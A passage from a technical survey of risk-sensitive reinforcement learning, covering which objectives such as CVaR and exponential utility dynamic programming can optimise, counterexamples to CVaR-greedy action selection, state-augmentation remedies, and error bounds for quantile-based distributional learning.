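In other words, the sure amount that makes up for giving up the gamble cannot depend on how much the agent already has. Marthe and colleagues differentiate this equation twice with respect to h, treating f as smooth, and set h = 0, where φ is 0 and its slope is 1/2. The result is

f″(x) = 4φ″(0) f′(x).

If φ″(0) = 0, f is a straight line and the objective is the mean. Otherwise f is a constant plus a multiple of exp(λx), with λ = 4φ″(0).

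Exponential utilities are indeed Bellman optimizable. Howard and Matheson published the recursion in 1972:

Q(x, a) = U_λ(R) + (1/λ) log E[exp(λ max over a′ of Q(X′, a′))].

In the example with the 20, when λ = −0.1, the gamble is worth 3.8 at the choice and the sure payment is worth 1. Evaluated from the start, choosing the gamble is worth 8.9 and choosing the sure payment is worth 6.5, so the gamble is better at both points. When λ = −1, the sure payment is better at both points. The preferred action changes at about λ = −0.69, but for any given λ it is the same at both points.

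The recursion does not need a return distribution, because it stores only one number for each state and action. Borkar adapted Q-learning, the standard method for learning mean returns from experience, to exponential utility in 2002. Marthe and colleagues conclude that distributional learning may help in practice, for example by making training more stable, but does not enlarge the set of objectives that backward induction can optimise. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, since no fixed value of λ corresponds to that objective.

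### Quantiles, the worst case and discounting

Quantiles can jump when a distribution changes slightly, so the theorem does not cover them. The same example shows that they still fail independence. Measured at the choice, the median is 1 for the sure payment and 0 for the gamble (taking the lower of the two middle values, as in the definition of a quantile). Measured from the start, it is 1 for the sure payment and 10 for the gamble, so the preference reverses.

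The worst-case return is an exception that backward induction can optimise, because raising the worst case at a later step never lowers it at an earlier one. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes continuity, and the worst case is not continuous. A disaster with a tiny probability barely changes the return distribution but still determines the worst case. Exponential utility approaches the worst case as λ goes to minus infinity.

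(Marthe and colleagues state independence with strict inequalities, which would wrongly exclude the worst case. Mixing a sure 1 and a gamble on 0 or 10 with a sure −5 gives both a worst case of −5, so a strict preference becomes a tie. Their proof establishes only the weaker version given above, which is enough for the theorem.)

| Objective | Independence | Translation | Continuous, for bounded returns | Bellman optimizable without discounting |
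|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average squared miss | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CVaR | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantile | No | Yes | No | No |
| Worst-case return | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

With discounting, the ranking must also stay the same when every return is multiplied by γ. Exponential utility does not meet this requirement. Because U_λ(γZ) = γU_γλ(Z), multiplying the returns by γ has the same effect on the ranking as weakening the aversion to risk. The mean is the only continuous objective that remains.

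Backward induction does maximise the exponential utility of the discounted total if it uses a rate of λγ^t at step t, as in evaluation. This method goes back to Chung and Sobel in 1987. (Marthe and colleagues print the exponent of γ with a minus sign.) The resulting policy changes over time. With γ = 0.9 and λ = −0.75, an agent that faces the choice between the sure 1 and the gamble at step 0 should take the sure 1. At step 1 the rate is −0.675, which is past the switching point, so the agent should gamble in the same state. As the rate shrinks towards zero, the agent comes close to maximising the mean. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes how such policies, which are generally not stationary, may eventually settle into a fixed rule.

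One can also keep λ fixed and reapply the utility at every step. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) points out that this recursive version always has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy. However, it does not measure the risk of the total return.

### Adding the threshold to the state

Static CVaR can be optimised if the policy may depend on more than the current state. The standard method comes from Bäuerle and Ott's *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011). It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which expresses CVaR as a maximum over thresholds s. The best achievable CVaR is then a maximum over both policies and thresholds, and the two maxima can be taken in either order. For a fixed s, the task is to minimise the average shortfall below s. Because this objective is an average, backward induction can optimise it once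 the state includes the amount still needed to reach s.

In terms of rewards (Bäuerle and Ott work with costs), the algorithm is as follows.

1. Replace each state x by pairs (x, s), where s is the amount still needed to reach the threshold. After a reward r, the new amount is (s − r)/γ.
2. At the end of the episode, charge a cost equal to s if s is positive, and nothing otherwise.
3. Work backwards to find the lowest achievable average shortfall w(x, s) for every pair. It is the minimum over actions of γE[w(X′, (s − R)/γ)].
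4. For the starting state x₀, find the threshold s* at which s − w(x₀, s)/α is highest. This highest value is the best static CVaR.
5. Start the episode with s*, take the minimising action at each pair, and update s after every reward.

Applied to the example with α = 0.5, the algorithm gives these values:

| Threshold s | Shortfall of the sure 1 | Average shortfall of the gamble | Best action | s − w(x₀, s)/α |
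|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Sure 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Either | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | Gamble | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | Gamble | 5 |
| 24 | 23 | 19 | Gamble | 1 |

The last column reaches its maximum of 5 for any threshold from 10 to 20, and the policy correctly gambles. Gambling is still right when the agent reaches the choice, because with 10 still needed it has the lower average shortfall, whereas an agent that recalculated its CVaR at that point would switch to the sure 1. For this reason, Bäuerle and Ott suggest treating s, not α, as the measure of a decision maker's risk aversion.

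The search over thresholds can fail, however. The last column is flat between s = 1 and s = 2, so a search that ends when small steps bring no improvement could stop there and return the sure 1. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the function generally lacks the single-peaked shape that would make such a search safe. The search therefore has to cover the whole range, and each threshold requires solving a separate decision problem.

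They tried the method on a casino game. A gambler starts with 5 units of capital and plays five rounds, staking any whole amount up to the current capital and winning each round with probability 0.8. Even this small game required thresholds over a range of 400. Staking everything every time maximises the mean, but the gambler ends with either 160 or nothing. In 100,000 simulated games, the worst 41.6% of outcomes averaged 0 under that policy and 9.63 under the policy computed for the 41.6% level. For the worst 2.5%, the best policy was never to bet, which guarantees 5.

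The idea is older than its use for CVaR. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it to a 1977 paper on expected utility. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still uses it, adding the accumulated cost to the state to handle static risk measures. The same approach works for quantiles. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) fixes a target, uses the augmented states to minimise the probability of ending at or below it, and raises the target as long as that probability can be kept under α.

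The drawback is size. With varied rewards, the amount still needed can take a huge number of values, and Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, call the augmented problem intractable except in very simple cases. They go back to exponential utility, compute the optimal policies for all values of λ, and choose among them with a lower bound on the CVaR:

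CVaR_α(Z) ≥ U_λ(Z) − log(α)/λ for every negative λ.

In the example, the best bound is about 2.8 for the gamble and 1 for the sure payment, so the method picks the right action even though it understates the gamble's CVaR of 5. It needs no augmentation, but it considers only policies that are optimal for some exponential utility, and these may not include the best policy for CVaR.

### Distributional dynamic programming on augmented states

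In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Pires and colleagues combine return distributions with an augmented state by adding a quantity called stock. Stock starts at a chosen value c and becomes (c + r)/γ after a reward r, so it is the negative of the amount still needed. The algorithm learns the full return distribution for every pair of state and stock, and chooses actions by applying the objective to the stock plus the future return.

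Because the stock already contains the past rewards, the translation condition is no longer necessary. The objective must still be indifferent to mixtures (essentially independence) and indifferent to γ, meaning that multiplying all returns by γ preserves their ranking. Pires and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for finite-horizon problems. If either fails, there is a decision process in which acting greedily is suboptimal, even when the algorithm starts from the optimal return distributions. For infinite-horizon discounted problems, they prove convergence if the objective is also Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance between return distributions. The gap to the best achievable value then shrinks in proportion to γⁿ after n rounds.

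| Objective, applied to stock plus future return | Limited length, no discounting | Limited length, discounted | Endless, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, or average shortfall below zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of ending above zero | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Average squared distance from zero | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Exponential utility with fixed λ | Yes | No | No |
| Whether a result below zero is impossible | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
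| CVaR | No | No | No |

Backward induction still cannot optimise CVaR itself, because CVaR does not satisfy independence even with a larger state. In the example with the 20, the agent has collected nothing when it reaches the choice, so the stock has not changed and ranking the two actions by CVaR still leads to the sure 1. To maximise static CVaR, the algorithm has to minimise the average shortfall and search over the starting stock, as Bäuerle and Ott do.

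These results are compatible with the theorem of Marthe and colleagues, who also discuss augmentation. The theorem concerns a fixed objective applied to the future return at each original state. Augmentation changes the states, and for CVaR it also replaces the objective with the mean of a final cost, which the theorem allows.

Static CVaR therefore doesn't require a distributional agent either. Pires and colleagues show how to turn such expected utilities into an ordinary reward on the augmented states. With a threshold of 10 and no discounting, gains beyond a total of 10 add nothing to the new reward. The sure 1 is then worth 1 and the gamble 5 on average, so an agent that learns only means picks the gamble. In episodes of limited length, learning distributions does slightly widen the range of objectives that can be optimised, adding some that are not expected utilities, such as whether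 a result below zero is impossible. One learned distribution can also be used to evaluate a policy under many objectives.

Pires and colleagues state that if the policy's average shortfall is within ε of the best, and the search tries starting stocks ε apart, the resulting CVaR is within 4ε of the best. This bound for the approximate version appears to lack a factor of 1/α, which matters most when the tail is small. Suppose one action always yields 0 and another yields −1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Their average shortfalls never differ by more than 0.05, but their CVaRs at 5% are 0 and −1.

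Pires and colleagues saw another effect of estimation errors in an agent they built from QR-DQN. In a small grid world, it mostly behaved as intended, heading for a safe reward of 1 when the CVaR level was low and more often for a risky reward of 3 when it was high. In some episodes, though, it collected nothing, which is a poor result at any level. They explain that these errors can make all actions look equally good, so the agent moves at random. Meanwhile, dividing by γ makes a negative stock more negative at every step, until no reachable reward could make up the shortfall.

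For infinite-horizon discounted problems, it is not known exactly which objectives backward induction can optimise. Pires and colleagues prove that every objective that is Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility, but they don't know whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary. Some kind of continuity probably is. Suppose the objective is the probability of a positive return, and at each step the agent can either take a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or wait and receive nothing. Waiting once doesn't lower this probability, because the agent can still take the reward later. Waiting is therefore tied for best at every step, but an agent that always waits never collects the reward. It is also not known whether an optimal return distribution always exists in these problems, and Pires and colleagues have yet to extend the theory to hard constraints, such as maximising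 the mean while keeping a separate measure of risk below a limit.

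## Counterexamples: what an agent learns when it picks actions by CVaR

Because backward induction cannot optimise CVaR in general, the CVaR-greedy rule must fail somewhere. Small counterexamples reveal the direction and size of its errors.

An agent trained for CVaR can perform poorly because it has the wrong objective or because it has learned the wrong distributions. More data and longer training can improve the distributions but not the objective.

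### The same risk, chosen early or late

Lim and Malik built small decision processes to test whether the rule finds the best policy for static or dynamic CVaR. In the two below, α = 0.3 and there is no discounting.

In the early-choice process, the agent starts by choosing between a sure reward of 0.01 and a two-stage lottery. With probability 0.5, the lottery leads to a state that always yields 1. Otherwise it leads to a state that yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the late-choice process, the agent has a 0.5 probability of immediately receiving 1, which ends the episode. Otherwise it chooses between a sure reward of 0.01 and a lottery that yields 0 or 1 with equal probability.

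| Process | Option | CVaR at the moment of choice | Static CVaR from the start | Dynamic CVaR from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early choice | Lottery | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Early choice | Sure 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Late choice | Gamble | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Late choice | Sure 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Viewed from the start, the lottery and the late gamble both return 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 with probability 0.75. The worst 30% of outcomes average (0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × 1)/0.3 = 0.167. In both processes, static CVaR is higher for the risky option and dynamic CVaR is higher for the sure payment. The rule takes the lottery in the early-choice process, which is too risky under dynamic CVaR, and the sure payment in the late-choice process, which is too cautious under static CVaR. It therefore optimises neither measure in general, even though the best policy in each process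 depends only on the current state.

The learned distributions are exact in both cases. In the late-choice process, the agent correctly predicts a return of 0.01 or 1 and a CVaR of 0.01, but it does not find a policy with a CVaR of 0.167.

The rule is mistaken because it uses the 30% level at the late choice, where the correct level is 60%. Only half of all episodes reach that choice, and they are the worse half, so the worst 30% of all episodes are the worst 60% of those that reach it. At the 60% level, the gamble has a CVaR of 0.167, which is more than the sure payment.

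Using the wrong level can also make the agent reckless. Suppose α = 0.5 and half of all episodes end at once with a return of 0. In the rest, the agent chooses between a sure 3 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. At the choice, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages 4, which is more than 3, so a CVaR-greedy agent gambles. From the start, however, the static CVaR is −2 if the agent gambles and 0 if it takes the sure 3. When it gambles, only the worst 10% of the episodes that reach the choice fall in the worst half overall, and those all return −20. A CVaR-greedy agent is therefore not a reliably conservative substitute for one that optimises static CVaR.

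### Other risk measures, and a certain loss

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the criticism to distortion risk measures, which average the quantiles of the return with weights that depend only on each quantile's level. CVaR gives equal weight to all levels up to α and none to the rest, while other measures change the weights gradually. The paper's theorem is that greedy updates do not in general solve the static problem for any distortion measure except the mean and linear functions of it. The printed proof gives a numerical example only for CVaR. For undiscounted returns, the theorem of Marthe and colleagues supports the wider claim, at least for distortion measures that are continuous in the Wasserstein distance.

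Zhou and colleagues' main example has two steps and uses CVaR at the 10% level. At each step, the agent can accept a sure loss of 5 or take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. At the second step, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are −10, so the agent accepts the loss of 5. Given that choice, the total return has a CVaR of −15 if the agent gambles at the first step and −10 if it accepts the loss, so it accepts the loss again and loses 10 for certain.

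Gambling twice yields 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. Its CVaR at 10% is (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79, which one table in the paper misprints as 7.9. The rule gives up 89 units of CVaR to avoid a 1% chance of losing 20, because at the second step it does not count the gain that will usually cover a loss.

Ties between actions can also prevent the estimate from settling. If the sure loss is 10 instead of 5, both actions at the second step have a CVaR of −10. Gambling at the first step then has a CVaR of −20 or 79, depending on how the agent breaks the tie, so the estimate keeps changing if the tie-breaking varies between updates. When actions tie on their mean, the choice between them doesn't affect the estimated mean.

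### What the rule costs trained agents

Lim and Malik also trained agents on a task with three decisions followed by an end state. At each decision, the agent chooses between two normally distributed rewards, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9.

Among policies that ignore past rewards, always drawing from the riskier distribution is best when α is above about 0.625, and always drawing from the safer one is best below that. For the last decision considered alone, the switch comes at about 0.83. When α is between these two values, the CVaR-greedy rule chooses the safer distribution in the last decision state when it should choose the riskier one.

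The gap arises because independent risks partly cancel. The CVaR of a normal distribution is its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and the multiple depends only on α. In a single decision, the riskier reward adds 0.2 to the mean and 0.6 to the standard deviation. Over all three decisions, it adds 0.54 to the mean and only 0.94 to the standard deviation, so the mean rises more for each unit of added standard deviation. (This formula puts the switches at about 0.65 and 0.81; Lim and Malik read theirs off plots.) The loss from the mistake is small here. At α = 0.7, the exact rule always picks the safer reward and gets a CVaR of 1.86, while the riskier policy gets 1.93.

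In training, Lim and Malik's corrected rule, described below, beat the CVaR-greedy rule at every CVaR level they tested, from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The CVaR-greedy rule's wrong objective cannot explain all of this gap, because near both ends of the range the rule, when computed exactly, chooses the same actions as the best policy that ignores past rewards. Any gap there must come from training errors or from the corrected agent adapting to the rewards it has already received.

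The second task was to decide when to exercise an option to sell a share at its starting price within 100 days. Lim and Malik fitted a price simulator to data from 2005 to 2015 for ten large US companies and trained agents on simulated prices. They then tested the agents on new simulated prices and on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The corrected rule gave a higher CVaR than the CVaR-greedy rule on both simulated and real prices, especially at low α. A risk-neutral agent did badly at low α.

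The simulated test used 1,000 episodes for each policy, but the real one used only ten for each stock. For a single policy and stock, CVaR at the 20% level is therefore the average payoff of the two worst episodes, although Lim and Malik averaged the results over three policies and ten stocks. The worst possible outcome is an option that expires worthless, with a payoff of zero, so the task doesn't test protection against large losses.

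On the Atari game Asterix, Lim and Malik trained IQN agents for 30 million steps with α = 0.25, using three random seeds and 100 evaluation episodes for each. The CVaR-greedy agent had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, even though its returns were more tightly concentrated. The corrected rule gave the most concentrated returns and, overall, the best CVaR.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues had found the opposite on Asterix, where their CVaR-greedy agent outscored the standard one. But they reported game scores for an agent with α = 0.1, while Lim and Malik measured the discounted return from the start of the game. With Lim and Malik's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value, so the return depends mostly on the opening of the game. Lim and Malik also warn that longer training might change the ranking. With three seeds,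 the Asterix result is weak evidence about the size of the effect, and it doesn't show whether the cause is a wrong objective or unfinished learning.

### A running threshold

Lim and Malik's correction borrows the threshold of Bäuerle and Ott but avoids learning a separate distribution for every threshold. It works as follows.

1. In the starting state, pick the action whose learned return distribution has the highest CVaR at level α, and set s to the α-quantile of that distribution.
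2. After each reward, update s as Bäuerle and Ott do.
3. In every later state, pick the action with the smallest average shortfall below s, calculated from its learned distribution.

During training, the agent stores the current threshold with each observed transition and uses it to pick the next action when computing the update. This requires only a small change to QR-DQN or IQN.

In the late-choice process, suppose the agent has learned the return distribution of the best policy, which is 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 otherwise. The 30% quantile is 1, so s = 1. If the agent reaches the choice, it has received nothing and s is still 1. The gamble's average shortfall is 0.5 and the sure payment's is 0.99, so the agent correctly gambles.

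Lim and Malik proved that this procedure follows the best policy for static CVaR if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and if the learned distributions exactly match that policy's. Under further conditions, exact updates also leave those distributions unchanged. They list as an open problem whether training reaches those distributions from other starting estimates.

In the late-choice process, an agent can get stuck on a suboptimal policy. Suppose it expects to take the sure 0.01. Its predicted return is then 0.01 or 1, so the 30% quantile is 0.01. At the choice, the sure payment has no shortfall below 0.01, while the gamble has an average shortfall of 0.005. The agent therefore takes the sure payment, as it predicted, and exact updates never change its choice. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming thresholds from the best policy, which a learning agent doesn't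 know. However, Lim and Malik saw their method converge to the best policy on simple processes, including some where that policy is not stationary.

A single distribution for each state and action can describe only one way of continuing, but the best continuation may depend on the threshold. Stored thresholds also go out of date as the policy changes, so Lim and Malik suggest updating them during training.

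### Predicting the whole episode

Zhou and colleagues propose a different remedy, Trajectory Q-Learning. Their agent predicts the return of the whole episode, including past rewards, from the sequence of states and actions so far, which a recurrent neural network summarises. It then picks the action whose whole-episode return scores best on the risk measure. In the two-step example, for an agent that has gambled once, gambling again has a CVaR of 79 and taking the sure loss has a CVaR of −15, so the agent correctly gambles again.

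Zhou and colleagues tested Trajectory Q-Learning on a small grid where each step gave a reward of -2, some cells gave a certain reward of 20, and others gave 100 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise. An IQN agent with the CVaR-greedy rule learned to collect the certain rewards. Lim and Malik's method found a slightly better policy, and Trajectory Q-Learning found the best one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker result of Lim and Malik's method to its approximate threshold. On a version of the Mountain Car control task with random penalties, Trajectory Q-Learning clearly beat a CVaR-greedy baseline when the penalties were large, but the two performed similarly when the penalties were small.

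The method assumes that only rewards are random and that each action leads to a known next state. It needs this assumption because otherwise reaching a state can reveal that the agent has been unlucky. In the late-choice process, for example, an agent at the choice has already missed the reward of 1. From there, the whole-episode return has a CVaR of 0 with the gamble and 0.01 with the sure payment. The agent therefore takes the sure payment, making the same mistake as the CVaR-greedy rule, because it remembers its own past but ignores the episodes that went another way.

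The recorded sequence also omits the rewards the agent received, so the agent cannot respond to them, although the best policy for static CVaR may need to. Zhou and colleagues proved that improving a policy this way never lowers the risk measure, but they note that updates from an arbitrary starting estimate may not converge, and they describe their test environments as toy problems.

### Carrying a risk level from state to state

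If the CVaR-greedy rule fails because it uses the wrong level, one could try to carry the right level along. A formula that Pflug and Pichler published in 2016 does this for a fixed policy. If the next state is s with probability p_s, then

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s CVaR_(αζ_s/p_s)(Z given s).

Here ζ_s is the share of the overall tail that comes from state s. The shares add up to 1, and none can exceed p_s/α. The level αζ_s/p_s is the fraction of that state's outcomes that belong to the tail. When the agent gambles in the late-choice process, the whole tail comes from the choice state, so that state has ζ_s = 1 and level 0.3 × 1/0.5 = 0.6, as found above.

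In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned this kind of decomposition into a method for finding policies by adding the risk level to the state and picking the best action for each state and level. The method is attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the amount still needed has no natural limits. One calculation also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level. Later work built on the method, including Stanko and Macek's distributional algorithm and Jin and colleagues' motion planning for automated vehicles.

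Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method can fail however finely one divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, α = 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state always yields 10. In the other, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Let ζ be the share of the tail that comes from the state with the choice. The sum in the formula is then:

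| Share ζ | Gamble | Sure 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all shares | −14 | 0 | 4 |

For a fixed action, the lowest value in its column is the true CVaR, which is −14 for the gamble and 0 for the sure payment. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0. The method picks the better action for each share and then takes the lowest result, which is 4. No policy achieves this, because the agent has to commit to one action, and that action determines which outcomes form the tail. The method swaps the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over shares, which can raise the value.

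The error can also lead to a bad policy. In another example from Hau and colleagues, again with α = 0.5, the method predicts a CVaR of 100 and picks an action whose true CVaR is 0, although a third action would achieve 50. This loss in CVaR can be arbitrarily large.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced this failure to a conflict between the risk levels needed to measure the tail and the levels at which the policy takes the actions being measured. In that example, one starting state offers a choice, and the policy takes a sure 0 there at risk levels up to 0.5 and a gamble at higher levels. The other starting state yields 200. The method keeps the level at 0.5, so the agent takes the sure 0, and the method reports the average of 0 and 200, even though the worst half of the actual returns is all zeros. To count those zeros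 properly, the method would have to assign a level of 1 to the state with the choice, but at that level its policy would gamble instead.

Godbout and Durand also proved that the reported value is never below the true CVaR of the resulting policy, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The value is correct when the risk levels can be made consistent, which is always possible for policies that depend only on the current state.

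A single policy also can't always be optimal for all starting levels. In the same example, the best actions for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are all different, but each starting level leads to the same state with the same risk level of 0.5, so no rule based only on the state and the risk level can pick all three. This limit applies to every algorithm that searches among such rules, so Godbout and Durand advise training for one target level. They don't know whether a rule with a correct value always exists for a single starting level.

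Bäuerle and Ott avoid these errors by adding the amount still needed to the state. The table of lowest achievable shortfalls doesn't depend on α, so the same full table works for every α, and only the starting threshold has to change. Godbout and Durand, however, describe the approach as limited to one starting level.

Quantiles, unlike CVaR, can safely be optimised through risk levels. The method treats α, the maximum allowed chance of a return below some value, as a budget and searches for the best way to divide it among the next states. The

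policy and the division are both chosen to maximise the quantile, so the order of the two searches doesn't matter. Hau and colleagues proved this for episodes of fixed length.

### Telling a wrong objective from a wrong prediction

Comparing an agent's predicted CVaR with the CVaR of its simulated returns, as an audit does, detects some of these failures but misses others.

| Source of the failure | Remains with exact calculation | Predicted CVaR matches actual returns |
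|---|---|---|
| CVaR-greedy rule used for static CVaR | Yes | Yes, if the learned distributions are accurate |
| Running threshold stuck at a poor value | Yes | Yes, if the learned distributions are accurate |
| Risk levels carried between states | Yes | No, the prediction can be too high |
| Errors in the learned distributions | No | Often not |

A CVaR-greedy agent in the late-choice process would pass the audit, since it predicts a CVaR of 0.01 and gets 0.01. An agent that carries risk levels could fail even after perfect training, and more data would not help. Checking whether a well-calibrated agent has the wrong objective requires comparing its CVaR with that of other policies. In small problems, one can calculate the best static CVaR exactly with an augmented state. In larger ones, a risk-neutral agent is a useful minimum standard, which the CVaR-greedy agent failed to meet on Asterix.

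## Error bounds: how far learned tail quantiles can be from the true ones

An agent with the right objective can still misjudge risk because its learned return distributions are wrong. Part of this error remains even with unlimited data, because the agent stores only an approximation of each distribution and computes each new approximation from the last. For example, a quantile agent can miss a loss that is rare at each step but quite likely over an episode.

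Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. Each step has a 0.1% chance of a disaster that gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode, and all other rewards are 0. The chance of a disaster during the episode is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, so the CVaR at 5% is −100. Suppose also that an agent stores 200 quantiles per state in a table and works backwards with exact updates. At the last step, the disaster has a probability of 0.1%, which is below the lowest stored level of 0.25%, so all 200 values are 0. The update for the step before uses these zeros, so it includes only that step's own 0.1% chance of disaster, and all its values are 0 too. The same happens at every earlier step, so at the start of the episode the agent predicts a return of 0 with certainty.

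| Stored quantiles | Predicted chance of disaster | Predicted CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 0 |
| 500 | 0.2% | −4 |
| 600 | 16.7% | −100 |
| 1,000 | 10% | −100 |
| Exact calculation | 9.5% | −100 |

Each update rounds the probability of disaster to a multiple of 1/K, where K is the number of stored quantiles. With 600 quantiles, the agent in effect rounds 0.1% up to 0.167% at every step. With 500, it in effect rounds the first 0.1% up to 0.2% and every later 0.1% down to zero.

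### How the errors add up

Replacing a distribution by N quantiles changes it by at most its range divided by 2N, measured by the Wasserstein distance (the average gap between quantiles). The next update starts from the distorted distribution and adds an error of its own. For episodes of H steps without discounting, Marthe and colleagues bound the total by

H × (range of returns) / (2N).

The range usually grows with H too, so the bound grows like H². In the disaster example with 200 quantiles, the bound is 100 × 100/400 = 25 and the actual distance is 9.5.

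With discounting, each update shrinks the inherited error by a factor of γ. Let W be the largest distance between the learned and true distributions at any state, once the learned ones have settled. Then W ≤ γW + range/(2N), so W ≤ range/(2N(1 − γ)). *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and 200 quantiles, returns can range from −100 to 100 and the bound is 50. If all randomness ends after k steps, the bound is multiplied by 1 − γᵏ, which makes it 4.8 for k = 10.

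The first bound for quantile methods, from 2019, was much looser. Rowland and colleagues called a set of K statistics ε-approximately Bellman closed if the average of the K errors is at most ε at every state and action, for every policy and every decision process in a given class. For quantiles they proved this with

ε = 2R(5 − 2γ) / ((1 − γ)²K),

where R is the largest reward size. With the same numbers as before, ε is about 302, more than the whole range of 200. The proof charges three projections for each update, each at twice the necessary rate, which explains the factor of six between the two main terms.

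### From the average to the tail

Because CVaR can change by up to 1/α times the Wasserstein distance, the finite-horizon bound for CVaR is

H² × (range of one reward) / (2Nα).

For 70 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and 1,000 quantiles, the error bound is 24.5 at α = 0.1 and 245 at α = 0.01, while the return always lies between 0 and 70.

Marthe and colleagues compared their bounds with the actual errors on a chain of this length, where each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and the exact values are easy to calculate. The bound on the Wasserstein distance was about twice the measured distance. For CVaR at the 10% and 25% levels, they divided the bound by five to bring it close to the measured errors, which implies an error of around 5 at α = 0.1.

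One can work out by hand where this error comes from. An update turns each stored value v into v and v + 1, with half the probability each. The new lowest quantile is the smallest of these 2,000 values, which is just the old lowest value. It starts at 0 and stays there, while the true quantile at that level climbs to 21. By the same reasoning, the second-lowest value never exceeds 1, the third never exceeds 2, and so on. The computed CVaR at 10% is then at most 24.3, against a true value of 27.7. At 1%, a level that Marthe and colleagues did not test, it is at most 4.5, against a true value of 23.9. (This assumes that ties between quantiles go to the lower value. Under the opposite rule, the lower tail would come out too thin.)

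The bound of 245 is far above the error of about 20, but an error of 20 is still enough to make the 1% CVaR useless. A bound wider than the range of returns guarantees nothing, since any guess within the range would satisfy it, and it is not evidence that the error is large. It is mainly useful for showing how many quantiles a guarantee would need. This chain would need 245,000 to bring the bound at α = 0.01 down to 1.

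### When the average hides one bad quantile

The 2019 bound limits only the average error over the stored quantiles. In an appendix, Rowland and colleagues give an example where the learned median is wrong for every odd number K of stored quantiles. The agent moves to x₁ with probability just under one half and to x₂ otherwise. State x₁ yields 1 and state x₂ yields −1, except that each yields 0 with probability just under 1/(2K). These exceptions are too rare to affect the stored quantiles, which are all 1 at x₁ and all −1 at x₂. Since x₂ is slightly more likely, the learned median at the start is −γ. The true median is 0, because the exceptions push the probability of −γ below one half.

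A similar construction produces an error in the lowest quantile. With 200 quantiles, let x₁ yield −100 with probability 0.2% and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ always yield −100. The agent moves to x₂ with probability 0.125% and to x₁ otherwise. The total chance of losing 100 is about 0.325%, so the true 0.25% quantile is −100. But the agent predicts 0, because it stores only zeros at x₁ and the 0.125% chance of reaching x₂ is below 0.25%. The Wasserstein error is only about 0.325, but all of it lies in the worst 5% of outcomes, so the CVaR at 5% is off by 0.325/0.05, or about 6.5.

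The corresponding example for C51 is less harmful. It uses two reward distributions that look identical on the grid. After discounting with γ = 2/3, one of the smoothed probabilities that C51 in effect stores should be 0 for one distribution and 1/6 for the other. C51 gives 1/6 for both, and a finer grid does not fix this. But the error affects only a range of returns about as wide as the grid spacing, so it distorts CVaR less as the grid gets finer. In the quantile examples, a tiny amount of probability moves a long way, which is the kind of error that matters most for rare disasters.

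### The distortions of each method

If the grid covers every possible return, C51's projection moves probability by at most one grid spacing per step. After H steps, no outcome or average of outcomes has moved by more than H spacings. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, bound the CVaR error of such a grid by HΔ, where Δ is the largest spacing. Unlike the quantile bound, this one has no factor of 1/α. On the 70-step chain, a grid of 1,000 values gives a bound of about 4.9 at every α, and a grid of the 71 whole numbers from 0 to 70 produces no error.

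However, C51's user has to know the range of returns in advance. With the standard grid from −10 to 10, C51 stores the −20 outcome of the earlier five-outcome action as −10. The action's estimated CVaR at 5% is then −7.1 instead of −11, and adding grid points inside the same range barely changes this. In the 100-step disaster example, C51 would estimate the 9.5% probability correctly but get the size of the loss wrong.

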